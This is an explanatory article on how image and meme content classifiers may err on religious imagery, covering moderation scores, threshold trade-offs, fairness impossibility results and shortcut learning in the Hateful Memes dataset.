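# Religious Imagery and Bias in Hateful and Harmful Content Classifiers

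## Content classifiers, religious imagery and the two kinds of error

A content classifier is a model that scores or labels an item, such as a photograph or a post, for a category such as "hateful" or "violent". Social media platforms run classifiers on what people upload, and AI companies run them on what people send to a model and what the model produces.

Religious images can be hard to classify. A crucifixion shows a man dying under torture, a photograph of Eid al-Adha may show the slaughter of a sheep, and a cartoon of a bishop may be an attack on Catholics or ordinary satire. The question is whether classifiers err more often, or in a different direction, when an image shows a religious symbol, a member of the clergy, worship or sacred art. No published study appears to have measured both kinds of error for religious images as a category. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect.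 It concerns religious words, religious groups or the associations that models learn, and may not carry over to images.

### From image to decision

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a typical service. A developer sends text or an image, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate. The score is the model's confidence that the category applies. The threshold is the score above which a system flags an item. For one frame of a war film, the model returned 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and it flagged the frame only for violence. The company that runs the application decides whether to remove a flagged image, send it to a human reviewer or do nothing. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as an automatic decision to block.

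OpenAI's classifier scores only text for hate and harassment, so an image without text gets a hate score of 0. The classifier cannot flag a photograph of a vandalised synagogue as hateful, though it can flag a painting of a martyrdom as violent. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division at the social network Bluesky, where software from the vendor Hive applies the labels for pornography, nudity, graphic media and self-harm, while human moderators apply "intolerance", "rude" and "threat". In both systems, software is more likely to assess a religious picture without words for blood or nudity than for hate.

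### Types of system

The simplest design is the fixed-category image classifier. Its developers choose a list of categories, collect examples of each and train a model to tell them apart. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of these models cover a single domain, such as nudity, and struggle with new categories. Newer systems also use fixed lists. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports six categories in Google's ShieldGemma, nine in LlavaGuard and fourteen in Meta's Llama Guard. An operator can switch off a category in Llama Guard, but changing the structure of the list requires retraining.

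Meme classifiers have to combine a picture with its caption, because a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can make a hateful meme together. The usual training and test set is Hateful Memes, a dataset of about 10,000 labelled memes that Facebook released in 2020. It includes "benign confounders", items that defeat any model relying on the picture alone or the words alone. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two families of meme classifier. The first builds on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers in a shared space, where a picture is close to a sentence that fits it. The developer adds a component that combines the two lists and classifies the result. The second family adapts a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text.

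Classifiers can combine a meme's text and image in simple or elaborate ways. The late-fusion models in *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, simply join the outputs of a text encoder and an image encoder. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) instead trains a gate that adjusts how much weight the image and the text each get. That weighting could matter for religious memes, because a classifier that relies heavily on a picture of a mosque may give the caption too little weight.

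Symbol detectors check whether an image contains a particular symbol. Some draw a box around it, as the YOLO family of object detectors does, while others return only the probability that it is present. Two vendors, Sightengine and Hive, sell detectors for religious content, but neither product's output indicates whether that content is harmful. According to Hive's documentation, its image-characteristic classes, which include religious icons, are rarely used directly for moderation. They are more useful in combination with other classifiers, or for collecting a topic slice, meaning all the items in a test set that share a subject. Hate symbols are harder to detect because some shapes, most notably the swastika, have both sacred and hateful uses.

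The newest type is the vision-language guard, which takes a written policy along with the image. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes a guard that checks content against the rules it receives and returns a verdict and the rule that triggered it. The guard answers at once in fast mode and works through the rules one by one before answering in slow mode. If no active rule covers a risk, it may label the image safe. An operator can thus add an exception for sacred art by writing a sentence in the policy, without retraining the guard.

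The guard may not apply every sentence in a policy. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. When they asked two open models to justify their own decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, about 40% of Bluesky's 177 rules were never cited by either model.

### The four outcomes and their rates

Every decision has one of four outcomes. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 images, of which 100 really violate the policy.

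| | Classifier flags the image | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Image violates the policy | 80 (correct flag) | 20 (false negative, or under-flagging) |
| Image is acceptable | 45 (false positive, or over-flagging) | 855 (correct pass) |

The base rate is the share of items that violate the policy, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of violating items that it misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, here 80 of 125 images, or 64%.

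The two errors hurt different people. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial text moderation services, links a high false negative rate to users being left unprotected from hate speech, and a high false positive rate to users losing the chance to express themselves. For example, blocking a parish's photographs of a Good Friday procession harms the parish, while allowing a meme that calls Muslims vermin harms Muslims.

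These measures can differ widely, as figures from Bluesky show. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Every post that Bluesky's own system had flagged was a violation, a precision of 100%, but the system had caught only 12% of the violations. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full written policy, caught 67%, with a precision of 55%. That implies a false positive rate of about 1.5%. Because acceptable posts far outnumbered violations, this small share of them made up nearly half of what Gemini flagged. The sample held fewer than thirty violations, so the percentages are rough, but on any platform where harmful posts are rare, even a low false positive rate can make a large share of flags wrong.

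Herrmann and colleagues measure the direction of error by subtracting the false positive rate from the false negative rate. For LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model that they trained on the original "hateful" labels, the difference was 0.74, which means the model missed hateful memes at a much higher rate than it flagged harmless ones. With more detailed labels, the difference fell to 0.42. An overall figure like this can hide a topic on which the false positive rate is higher than the false negative rate.

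### What religious imagery includes

Religious imagery means images whose focus is a sacred symbol, religious dress, clergy, a place of worship, a rite, sacred art or scripture. This excludes images in which these appear only as minor details. Sightengine's *Religious Content Detection* page explains that its model would typically ignore a small cross pendant in a portrait but flag a close-up of the same cross.

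Vendors also define the category differently. Sightengine covers all the kinds of image just listed. Hive's *Class Descriptions* limit its religious-icons class to humanoid sacred figures, such as Mary, Ganesha or the Buddha, and exclude symbols, places of worship, people at worship, modern clergy, holy books and text. Sightengine would count a photograph of a priest saying Mass as religious, but Hive would do so only if a statue or painting of a sacred figure were in view. Error rates computed on images collected under the two definitions would therefore measure different things.

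The table below lists each kind of image with the harm categories it might resemble. These pairings are possible confusions, not measured errors. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes many of these categories in its policy catalogue for testing image guards.

| Kind of image | Examples | Harm category it might resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Cross, crescent, Star of David, Hindu or Buddhist swastika, Sikh khanda | Hate or extremist symbols; weapons, since the khanda depicts blades |
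| Dress and clergy | Vestments, turbans, face veils, the Sikh kirpan (a ceremonial dagger) | Extremism; weapons |
| Places | Mosques, temples, shrines, cemeteries | Terrorism or violence, where the picture shows damage or a funeral |
| Rites | Animal sacrifice, self-flagellation, infant baptism, communion wine | Animal slaughter; self-harm; child nudity; alcohol |
| Sacred art | Crucifixions, martyrdoms, Adam and Eve, the naked Christ Child | Graphic violence; nudity; sexual content involving minors |
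| Scripture as text | Verses on placards, Arabic calligraphy, quotations about divine punishment | Hate speech; threats; extremist flags, some of which carry the Islamic creed |

Many of these cases depend on a policy's exemptions. Song and colleagues' policy for creative communities permits nudity in art, so it would allow a painting of a nude Eve. Their policy for medical reference sites has no general exemption for art and would block the same painting. Their catalogue has a "Cultural & Religious Sensitivity" category, but its six attributes are pork, beef, alcohol, tattoos, offensive gestures and taboo acts. A guard could therefore do well on that category without having to recognise an icon or a cleric.

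### Attacks on believers and mockery of belief

Hate speech rules generally protect people. Facebook's definition for the Hateful Memes dataset covers attacks on people based on characteristics that include religion, and YouTube's *Hate speech policy* likewise protects "individuals or groups" and does not mention attacks on beliefs. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy explicitly bars direct attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions", so a meme that compares Muslims to pigs breaks the rule, while one that calls the Quran or the Catholic Church absurd ordinarily does not.

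The line has been contentious inside the company. Facebook's *Attacks on Concepts v. People* (2021), a set of slides from an internal policy forum, sets out four options considered after disputes over caricatures of Muhammad and other content. Facebook could keep allowing every attack on a concept, judge attacks by local context, remove the most severe attacks on any concept, or protect religion, sexual orientation and gender identity specifically. Representatives of religious groups were among those who favoured more removal, while religious dissenters and free speech advocates preferred the existing rule. The argument for removal was that some concepts stand in for people, so an attack on a faith can intimidate its followers. The argument against was that a ban could silence people explaining why they had left a religion.

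The forum recommended judging by context, and Meta's current policy includes such a rule. The company removes an attack on a belief or institution when it judges that the post could soon contribute to violence, intimidation or discrimination against the people who hold that belief or belong to that institution. An image classifier alone is very unlikely to apply this rule correctly, because the relevant facts, such as an election or recent violence nearby, are not in the image.

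Meta also mistakenly removed a post in which an atheist criticised religion, and later conceded that the post broke no rule. The case, *Bengali debate about religion* (2024), went before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In an earlier case, about a protest in India against France, a majority of the Board held that people have the right to criticise religions and religious figures, and that believers have the right to express offence in return.

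Clergy are a difficult case because they are both individuals and representatives of an institution. Meta bans calling people sexual predators on the basis of their religion, but it exempts groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes". The ban therefore covers a meme calling Catholics child abusers but not one about priests who abused children. A meme calling priests in general child abusers is harder to classify, because priesthood is an occupation and Meta gives occupations only some protection, when a post mentions them together with a protected trait. The classifier has to distinguish these cases using a picture of a man in a clerical collar and a short caption.

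Crude language can also be confused with intolerance. Herrmann and colleagues relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset for incivility, meaning a rude tone, and separately for intolerance, meaning content that attacks groups or pluralism. They found that 13% of the memes were rude but not intolerant, as a vulgar joke about God can be. Another 6% were intolerant but polite, as a courteous call to keep Jews out of public office would be.

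Models differ in how they label such cases, and so do people. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models a vulgar post about Christ along with Bluesky's policy. One labelled it "intolerance" and the other "rude". Two researchers then reviewed the answers; one accepted both labels and the other preferred "intolerance".

A label for an image is therefore correct only under a stated policy, and the correct label can vary even within one company. For example, the advertising section of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules forbids slurs in any context, including those where Meta allows them in ordinary posts.

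### What counts as systematic bias

Systematic bias means an error rate that differs by topic under the same policy. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of every 1,000 acceptable images of clergy and 20 of every 1,000 acceptable images of other people. Its false positive rates are 6% and 2%, and if the samples are large enough to rule out chance, it over-flags clergy. The same comparison works for missed violations. A classifier could flag a smaller share of acceptable religious images than of acceptable secular ones, while missing a larger share of hateful religious images than of hateful secular ones. Complaints about wrongful removal would not reveal this bias towards leniency.

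An isolated mistake is weak evidence of bias. If a platform removes a photograph of Michelangelo's Pietà, that shows only that its classifier's false positive rate is above zero, which is true of practically every classifier in use. Assessing bias requires knowing how many acceptable images of sacred art the classifier allowed and how it treated comparable secular art.

Disagreeing with a policy is different from finding an error in the classifier. Song and colleagues' policy for general social media blocks any image of people slaughtering animals, with no exemption for ritual. A classifier that blocks a photograph of an Eid sacrifice under that policy has made no error. Muslims may fairly object to the policy, but the remedy is to rewrite it, since retraining the classifier would not help.

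Precision is a poor test of bias because it depends on the base rate of violations. The classifier in the first table has a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate. If it reviews 1,000 religious images, of which 20 violate the policy, it catches 16 of those and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. Its precision drops from 64% to about 25%, even though its error rates are the same for religious images as for the rest.

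Even a real difference in error rates doesn't show what caused it. Majumdar and colleagues list three places where bias can arise: the underlying model, the platform's policy and the past decisions that a company supplies as examples. The definition used here holds the policy fixed, but the difference could still come from the model or the examples. A guard that learns from moderators who routinely removed jokes about the clergy may keep removing them even if the written policy permits them.

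## How thresholds trade false alarms against missed harm

Raising a classifier's threshold makes it flag fewer acceptable images but miss more violating ones. A gap in error rates between religious and other images can therefore come from the threshold or from the scores themselves, and the two causes need different fixes.

### Pricing the two errors

Suppose a classifier estimates that an image has a probability p of violating the policy. Write c_FP for the cost of a false alarm and c_FN for the cost of a miss. Flagging the image is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting it pass is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper whenever

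p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss does four times as much damage as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging content is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a false alarm does four times as much damage as a miss, the threshold is 0.8. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived the general form of this rule and showed that the damage from each kind of error affects the decision only through the threshold, so doubling both amounts doesn't change the decision.

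The operator still has to judge how much harm each kind of error does, which depends on what a flag leads to. Deleting a family's baptism photographs does more harm than sending them to a reviewer for a few seconds, so the operator can set the threshold for review well below the threshold for removal.

The rule also assumes a calibrated score, meaning that about 30% of images scored 0.3 really violate the policy. A classifier can lose calibration when it moves to a platform where violations are rarer. Elkan's correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that violating and acceptable images each look the same as before. If developers calibrate a classifier on a test set where half the images violate the policy, then use it on a platform where 1% do, the correction gives an image scored 0.9 only about an 8% chance of being a violation.

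Some recent guards produce scores that leave almost no room to set a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two vision-language guards. GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When its false positive rate was held to 1%, it caught only about a tenth of the harmful items it otherwise would. ResponseGuard gives its verdict directly. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a simple correction cut that gap to 1.5.

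### The error rates on offer

Each threshold gives a classifier one false positive rate and one false negative rate. The ROC curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with the false positive rate on one axis and the share of violations caught (one minus the false negative rate) on the other. An operator can reach any point on the curve by moving the threshold, but needs a better model to get above it. The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary, is the probability that a randomly chosen violating image scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

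In an invented example, a classifier gives each image a raw score rather than a probability. Scores for acceptable images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for violating images follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. If the operator flags every image that scores above 1.5, it wrongly flags 6.7% of acceptable images (the false positive rate) and misses 30.9% of violating ones (the false negative rate).

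Suppose the classifier has learned to associate religious symbols with hate, so it adds 0.5 to the score of every religious image, hateful or harmless. With this score shift, both error rates for religious images become 15.9% at the same threshold. Harmless religious images trigger more than twice as many false alarms, while the classifier misses fewer hateful ones.

A different fault is weak separation, where acceptable religious images have scores distributed as N(0,1), like other acceptable images, but the scores of violating ones follow only N(1,1), perhaps because the hate lies in an allusion that the model doesn't recognise. The false positive rate stays at 6.7%, but the false negative rate rises to 69.1%.

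The table gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Other images | Religious images, shifted scores | Religious images, weak separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% / 6.7% | 50.0% / 2.3% | 30.9% / 30.9% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% / 15.9% | 30.9% / 6.7% | 15.9% / 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% / 30.9% | 15.9% / 15.9% | 6.7% / 69.1% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% / 50.0% | 6.7% / 30.9% | 2.3% / 84.1% |
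| 2.5 | 0.6% / 69.1% | 2.3% / 50.0% | 0.6% / 93.3% |

The shifted religious images lie on the same ROC curve as other images, so a threshold of 2.0 for religious images restores the original rates exactly. When the classifier separates harmful from acceptable religious images weakly, no threshold gives both a 6.7% false alarm rate and a 30.9% miss rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cuts the miss rate to 30.9%, but the classifier then also flags 30.9% of acceptable religious images. Fixing this requires a model that separates the two groups better, which new examples or reweighted training might produce.

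### Telling the two faults apart

An auditor using a single threshold can confuse scores that are too high or too low for a topic with a failure to separate violating from acceptable items within it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing several AUCs, which do not depend on a threshold. One uses only items from the topic. Another compares acceptable items from the topic with violating items from elsewhere, and falls when the topic's scores are too high. A third compares violating items from the topic with acceptable items from elsewhere, and falls when violations in the topic score too low.

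In the invented example, the AUC for other images is 0.92. After the shift, the AUC within religious images is still 0.92, but it is only 0.86 when acceptable religious images are compared with violating secular ones. Under weak separation, the AUC within religious images drops to 0.76.

Borkan and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit applied these measures to two versions of Perspective, the unit's own toxicity classifier. Harmless comments that discussed an identity tended to score too high. This bias was among the strongest for comments about Jewish people and among the weakest for comments about Christians. The results show that score shifts can differ by religion, but they come from text models from 2019 or earlier and don't show whether image classifiers have the same problem.

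*Lost in Moderation* contains a clear example of each fault, again in text. On ToxiGen, a set of partly machine-written statements with much implicit hate, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but missed 75.4% of the hateful statements, while wrongly flagging 1.2% of the harmless ones. It ranked the statements fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Its AUC on a test set weighted towards such statements was 0.49, no better than chance, so adjusting the threshold would have helped little.

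Image guards may separate harmful from harmless content less well than text guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that a simple measure based on GuardReasoner-VL's internal representation could separate the two with an AUC of 0.91 for text and 0.75 for images. ResponseGuard's precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, and its recall, the share of violations caught, fell from 87.1% to 81.9%. The suggested cause is the component that turns pictures into numbers, which both guards leave untrained, but nobody has tested this experimentally. These figures also don't isolate religious images.

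A single threshold can also affect some kinds of content much more than others. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) tested a detector of unsafe requests to vision-language models, dividing the unsafe requests into four kinds. The detector easily distinguished three kinds from safe requests across a range of thresholds, but catching more of the fourth meant refusing noticeably more safe requests. If hateful religious memes resemble the fourth kind, a platform's single threshold would largely determine how many of them get through, even if nobody considered religion when choosing it.

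### When violations are rare

The example so far has left out the base rate. Suppose 1% of 100,000 images violate the policy and the threshold stays at 1.5.

| Case | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other images | 691 | 6,614 | 9.5% |
| Religious images, shifted scores | 841 | 15,707 | 5.1% |
| Religious images, weak separation | 309 | 6,614 | 4.5% |

The last two rows have nearly the same precision, but the harm falls on different people. The shift adds about 9,100 false alarms and catches 150 more violations, while weak separation adds no false alarms and misses about 380 more violations.

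A threshold of 1.5 can be reasonable despite its low precision if the operator considers misses much worse than false alarms. A secular image that scores exactly 1.5 has a 2.7% chance of violating the policy, so the threshold is right for an operator who considers one miss as bad as 36 false alarms. That weighting could be reasonable if a flag only sends the image to a human reviewer, but it is hard to defend if a flag deletes the image. An operator who weighed the errors equally would set the threshold near 3.3. About two-thirds of the flags would then be correct, but the classifier would miss 90% of the violations.

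### Why the rates cannot all match

A platform might promise believers and everyone else the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and the same precision. If the base rates differ, it generally cannot keep that promise. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the relationship, with p now standing for the base rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

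This follows from the definitions. Correct flags make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of all images, and false alarms make up a share (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing false alarms by correct flags gives (1 − precision)/precision, and rearranging gives the equation. If two topics have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the classifier raises no false alarms. Bluesky's own filter raised almost none, but it missed most violations.

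In the earlier example, the classifier's precision fell from 64% to about 25% when the base rate dropped from 10% to 2%. To get back to 64% while still catching 80% of violations, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to 0.9%. It could not get there by catching more violations at the 5% rate, because it would have to catch 436% of them.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica called it biased because its error rates were worse for black defendants, and its vendor replied that its precision was the same for both races. Both descriptions were accurate. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

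In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. For images, their three conditions are that the score is calibrated within each topic, that acceptable images have the same average score across topics, and that violating images do too. All three can hold only if the topics have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly.

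In a calibrated topic, the average score equals the base rate p. That average is also p times the mean score of violating images plus (1 − p) times the mean score of acceptable ones. Two topics with different base rates can therefore share both means only if violating images average 1 and acceptable images average 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can nearly hold only when one of the two exceptions nearly holds.

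Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that this is less of a problem in practice than it seems. Few practitioners need exact equality, and many would accept gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. When they allowed such gaps, they found many possible models with nearly equal error rates and precision, even when base rates differed moderately.

That reassurance is weaker where violations are rare. With the invented example's false-alarm rate of 6.7% and miss rate of 30.9%, base rates of 39% and 51% give precisions of 87% and 92%, a gap most people could accept. Base rates of 1% and 2% give precisions of 9.5% and 17.4%. When base rates are this low, the difference in precision depends mainly on the ratio between them, and hateful images could easily be twice as common in one religious topic as in another.

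Hiding the topic from the classifier does not help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about the group, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes all information that predicts the outcome.

### Should religious images have their own threshold?

Separate thresholds are easy to implement and can equalise at least one error rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows that a classifier with one threshold per group can catch the same share of actual positives in each. A single threshold generally does not achieve this, even when scores are well calibrated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score calibrated for both. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate had more false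 positives and fewer misses.

Platforms already vary thresholds, though in the known example the threshold varied by location. After the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its classifier needed before removing graphic content from Israel and Gaza, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision that December. The change reduced the amount of harmful content missed but increased wrongful removals. The decision concerned a video of dead and injured people near the hospital, which Meta's systems removed and later restored. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary measures, but held that safety did not justify erring towards removing graphic images shared to condemn or document possible war crimes.

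The main objection to separate thresholds is that they treat faiths unequally. If an operator flags pictures of churches that score above 1.5 and pictures of mosques that score above 2.0, it will flag a church picture that scores 1.8 but not a mosque picture with the same score, which gives a Christian whose picture is removed clear grounds to complain.

But a single threshold can treat faiths unequally too. In the example with shifted scores, a religious image that scores 1.5 has a 1.0% chance of violating the policy, while a secular image with the same score has a 2.7% chance, so the shared threshold holds religious images to a stricter standard. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found the same pattern in COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five.

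Much of the disagreement disappears when the threshold applies to probabilities instead of raw scores. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) defines single-threshold fairness as using the same cut-off on the true probability for every group. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) treats a good approximation of that probability as a key condition for the rule to be optimal. In the shifted example, a raw score of 2.0 for a religious image and 1.5 for a secular one both mean a 2.7% chance of a violation. The two thresholds therefore apply the same standard, and an operator could get the same result by recalibrating the scores.

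When the scores are accurate but error rates still differ between groups, Corbett-Davies and Goel would generally keep one threshold. Error rates depend on how many items lie near the cut-off, so a topic with many borderline cases, such as satire about clergy, will produce more mistakes under the same standard. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found evidence of this in text when they gave four language models 421 sentence templates and changed only the group, with Muslims among the seven. Most of the apparent gaps in false positives vanished, because they had come from reclaimed slurs that the test set contained for only some groups. However, two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

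Forcing the rates to match can also do harm. Under weak separation, an image that scores 1.5 has the same 2.7% chance of violating the policy whether or not it is religious, so a threshold of 1.5 already minimises the total harm from errors for both groups. Lowering it to 0.5 for religious images would equalise the miss rates but raise the total harm from errors on those images by nearly a third. Equalising both error rates is worse still. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* shows that the group with the worst ROC curve sets the limit, so the operator would have to miss hateful secular images on purpose. If precision must be equal instead, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that the best rule sometimes selects the lowest-scoring members of one group, which here would mean flagging the images least likely to violate the policy.

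A single threshold is still not safe by default. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that calibration is a weak guarantee, and compare it to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their own finances. A classifier that gave every picture of a mosque the same score, equal to the share of such pictures that violate the policy, would be calibrated but could not tell which ones violate it. A score can also match biased past decisions perfectly and still overstate the risk. Wrongly removing pictures of worship may do more damage to a small community that depends on one platform, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harm can justify different thresholds. Someone then has to decide how much more weight to give one faith's photographs, and defend that decision in public.

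On balance, a separate threshold makes sense when an audit finds a score shift and the operator has enough labelled images to measure it. The threshold should apply only to the topics that show the shift, since "religious images" may combine one faith whose images tend to score high with another whose images tend to score low. The operator also needs a reliable way to detect the topic. If adding a cross to a picture were enough to get a more lenient threshold, people who post hateful memes would do so to avoid detection.

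Where a classifier struggles to separate harmful images from harmless ones, an operator can send uncertain images to human reviewers while developers improve the model. When ResponseGuard deferred the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the images it still decided fell from 20.1% to 8.4%. The reviewers would then have to judge the hardest religious images, and their errors would count toward the overall error rate.

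## What training data and image models associate with religion

Even before anyone sets a threshold, the labels a classifier learns from can skew its scores for religious images, as can the general-purpose image model that many classifiers are built on.

### How a topic becomes a shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier until its scores match the labels on its examples as closely as possible. It can use any feature that improves the match, including features unrelated to hate, which researchers call shortcuts. Suppose 350 of 1,000 training memes are hateful, and a mosque appears in 100 of the memes, 70 of which are hateful. Even if the classifier can't interpret the jokes, it can recognise a mosque, and it will make fewer mistakes on these memes if it treats a mosque as evidence of hate.

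The shortcut becomes unreliable when hateful images make up a different share of mosque pictures than they did in the training data. On a platform where one mosque picture in a hundred is hateful, the classifier may still score a tourist's photograph of the Blue Mosque as if seven in ten were hateful. This produces the score shift described earlier. A test set from the same source as the training data won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on that set too.

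Conversely, if hardly any of the hateful training memes show a Hindu temple, the classifier can learn to treat a temple as evidence that a meme is harmless, and it will then tend to miss attacks on Hindus.

### Religion in the Hateful Memes labels

Much of the hate in the Hateful Memes dataset targets religion. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook built the dataset from memes in public social media groups in the United States, replacing the original pictures with stock photographs. In the development set, which researchers use to tune their models, 39.3% of the hateful memes attacked a religion. Only race or ethnicity was a more common target, at 47.1%, and one meme could attack several groups.

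A year later, professional moderators relabelled the hateful memes for a competition at the fifth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH 5). *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes Detection* (Mathias, Nie and colleagues, 2021) reports that religion had the highest count among the 3,007 hateful memes in the training set.

| Group attacked | Hateful training memes | Share of hateful memes |
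|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1,078 | 35.9% |
| Race | 1,008 | 33.5% |
| Sex | 746 | 24.8% |
| Nationality | 325 | 10.8% |
| Disability | 255 | 8.5% |

These figures are the share of hateful memes that attack a religion. Whether a classifier can use religion as a shortcut for predicting hate depends on the share of memes about religion that are hateful. That share can't be calculated from the labels because the moderators recorded no topic for the 5,493 harmless memes. If 500 of those were about religion, 68% of religious memes would be hateful, and the shortcut would improve the classifier's predictions. If about 1,970 were, religious memes would be hateful as often as the rest of the training set, and knowing that a meme was about religion would not help a classifier predict whether it was hateful.

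In *Hateful Memes Challenge*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched meme captions for seven kinds of sensitive term, covering race, nationality, religion, gender, disability, pregnancy and profanity. Terms for religion, race and gender correlated most strongly with the hateful label. About 36% of the training set was hateful overall. The share was 23% among memes with no sensitive term, 42% among those with one kind, and 74.4% (590 of 793) among those with two kinds.

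The 74.4% covers any two of the seven kinds, so many of those memes may have nothing to do with religion. The search terms came largely from lists of slurs and disparaging names, which are more likely than neutral words like "church" to appear in an attack. The analysis covered only captions, so it doesn't show whether pictures of mosques or crosses were associated with the hateful label. It does show that a classifier could gain a lot from counting sensitive words.

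One WOAH 5 entry suggests that classifiers benefited from captions. Mathias and colleagues' caption-only system scored an AUC of 0.876 at identifying the group under attack, slightly better than their system that also used the pictures (0.865). They could not tell whether the caption-only system had picked up unintended biases in the data.

### What the benign confounders were meant to prevent

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook worried that a system might take the shortcut of linking words such as "black" and "white" with hate. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for the smallest change of picture or caption that would make it harmless. Meta AI said in its announcement that these harmless versions, called benign confounders, would help researchers build systems that avoid false positives. In the paper's illustration, "love the way you smell today" is an insult over a picture of a skunk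 and a compliment over a picture of roses.

A meme might pair a photograph of a mosque with a caption that makes it hateful. One non-hateful confounder keeps the mosque and changes the caption, and another keeps the caption and replaces the mosque. The mosque and the caption each appear once with each label, so a classifier can predict the label only from their combination.

For pictures, the method seems to have worked fairly well. Confounders make up 40% of the test set, and classifiers given only the picture reached an AUC of at most 0.58 on it, little better than chance. A classifier given only the caption reached 0.69, and the best combined model reached 0.75. But a classifier could still have learned a visual shortcut in training that didn't raise its score on the balanced test set.

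Captions have less protection, because when a caption was hateful on its own, annotators could not make the meme harmless by changing the picture. Kiela and colleagues found that this kind of hate often targeted religious groups. "Muslims" was among the most frequent words in these memes, but not in any category of harmless meme, so a classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of hate. Later error analyses fit that account. *Seeing Through VisualBERT* (2024) attributes a model's reaction to the name "Mohammed" to the dataset, and *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (2022) suggests that a similar reaction to "Islamic" comes from the text, not from its combination with the picture.

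The confounders may also have introduced a new shortcut. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), most hateful memes became harmless when given a new caption that just described the picture. A classifier could learn from this that a caption matching its picture is safe.

Facebook later made the test harder. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes a second development set with 140 harmless confounders, chosen because VisualBERT, a model that processes captions and pictures together, had misclassified them. A second test set had confounders of the same type. These additions can show that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but they don't stop a classifier trained on the original examples from using it.

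### A dataset of religious hate

Hamza and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Religiously Hateful Social Media Memes Classification Based on Textual and Image Data*, collected more than 2,000 memes to study religious hate specifically. They added Facebook's memes to the collection and trained VisualBERT to detect religious hate. The model reached an accuracy of 70% and an AUC of 0.78, compared with the 0.5 AUC expected from random guessing.

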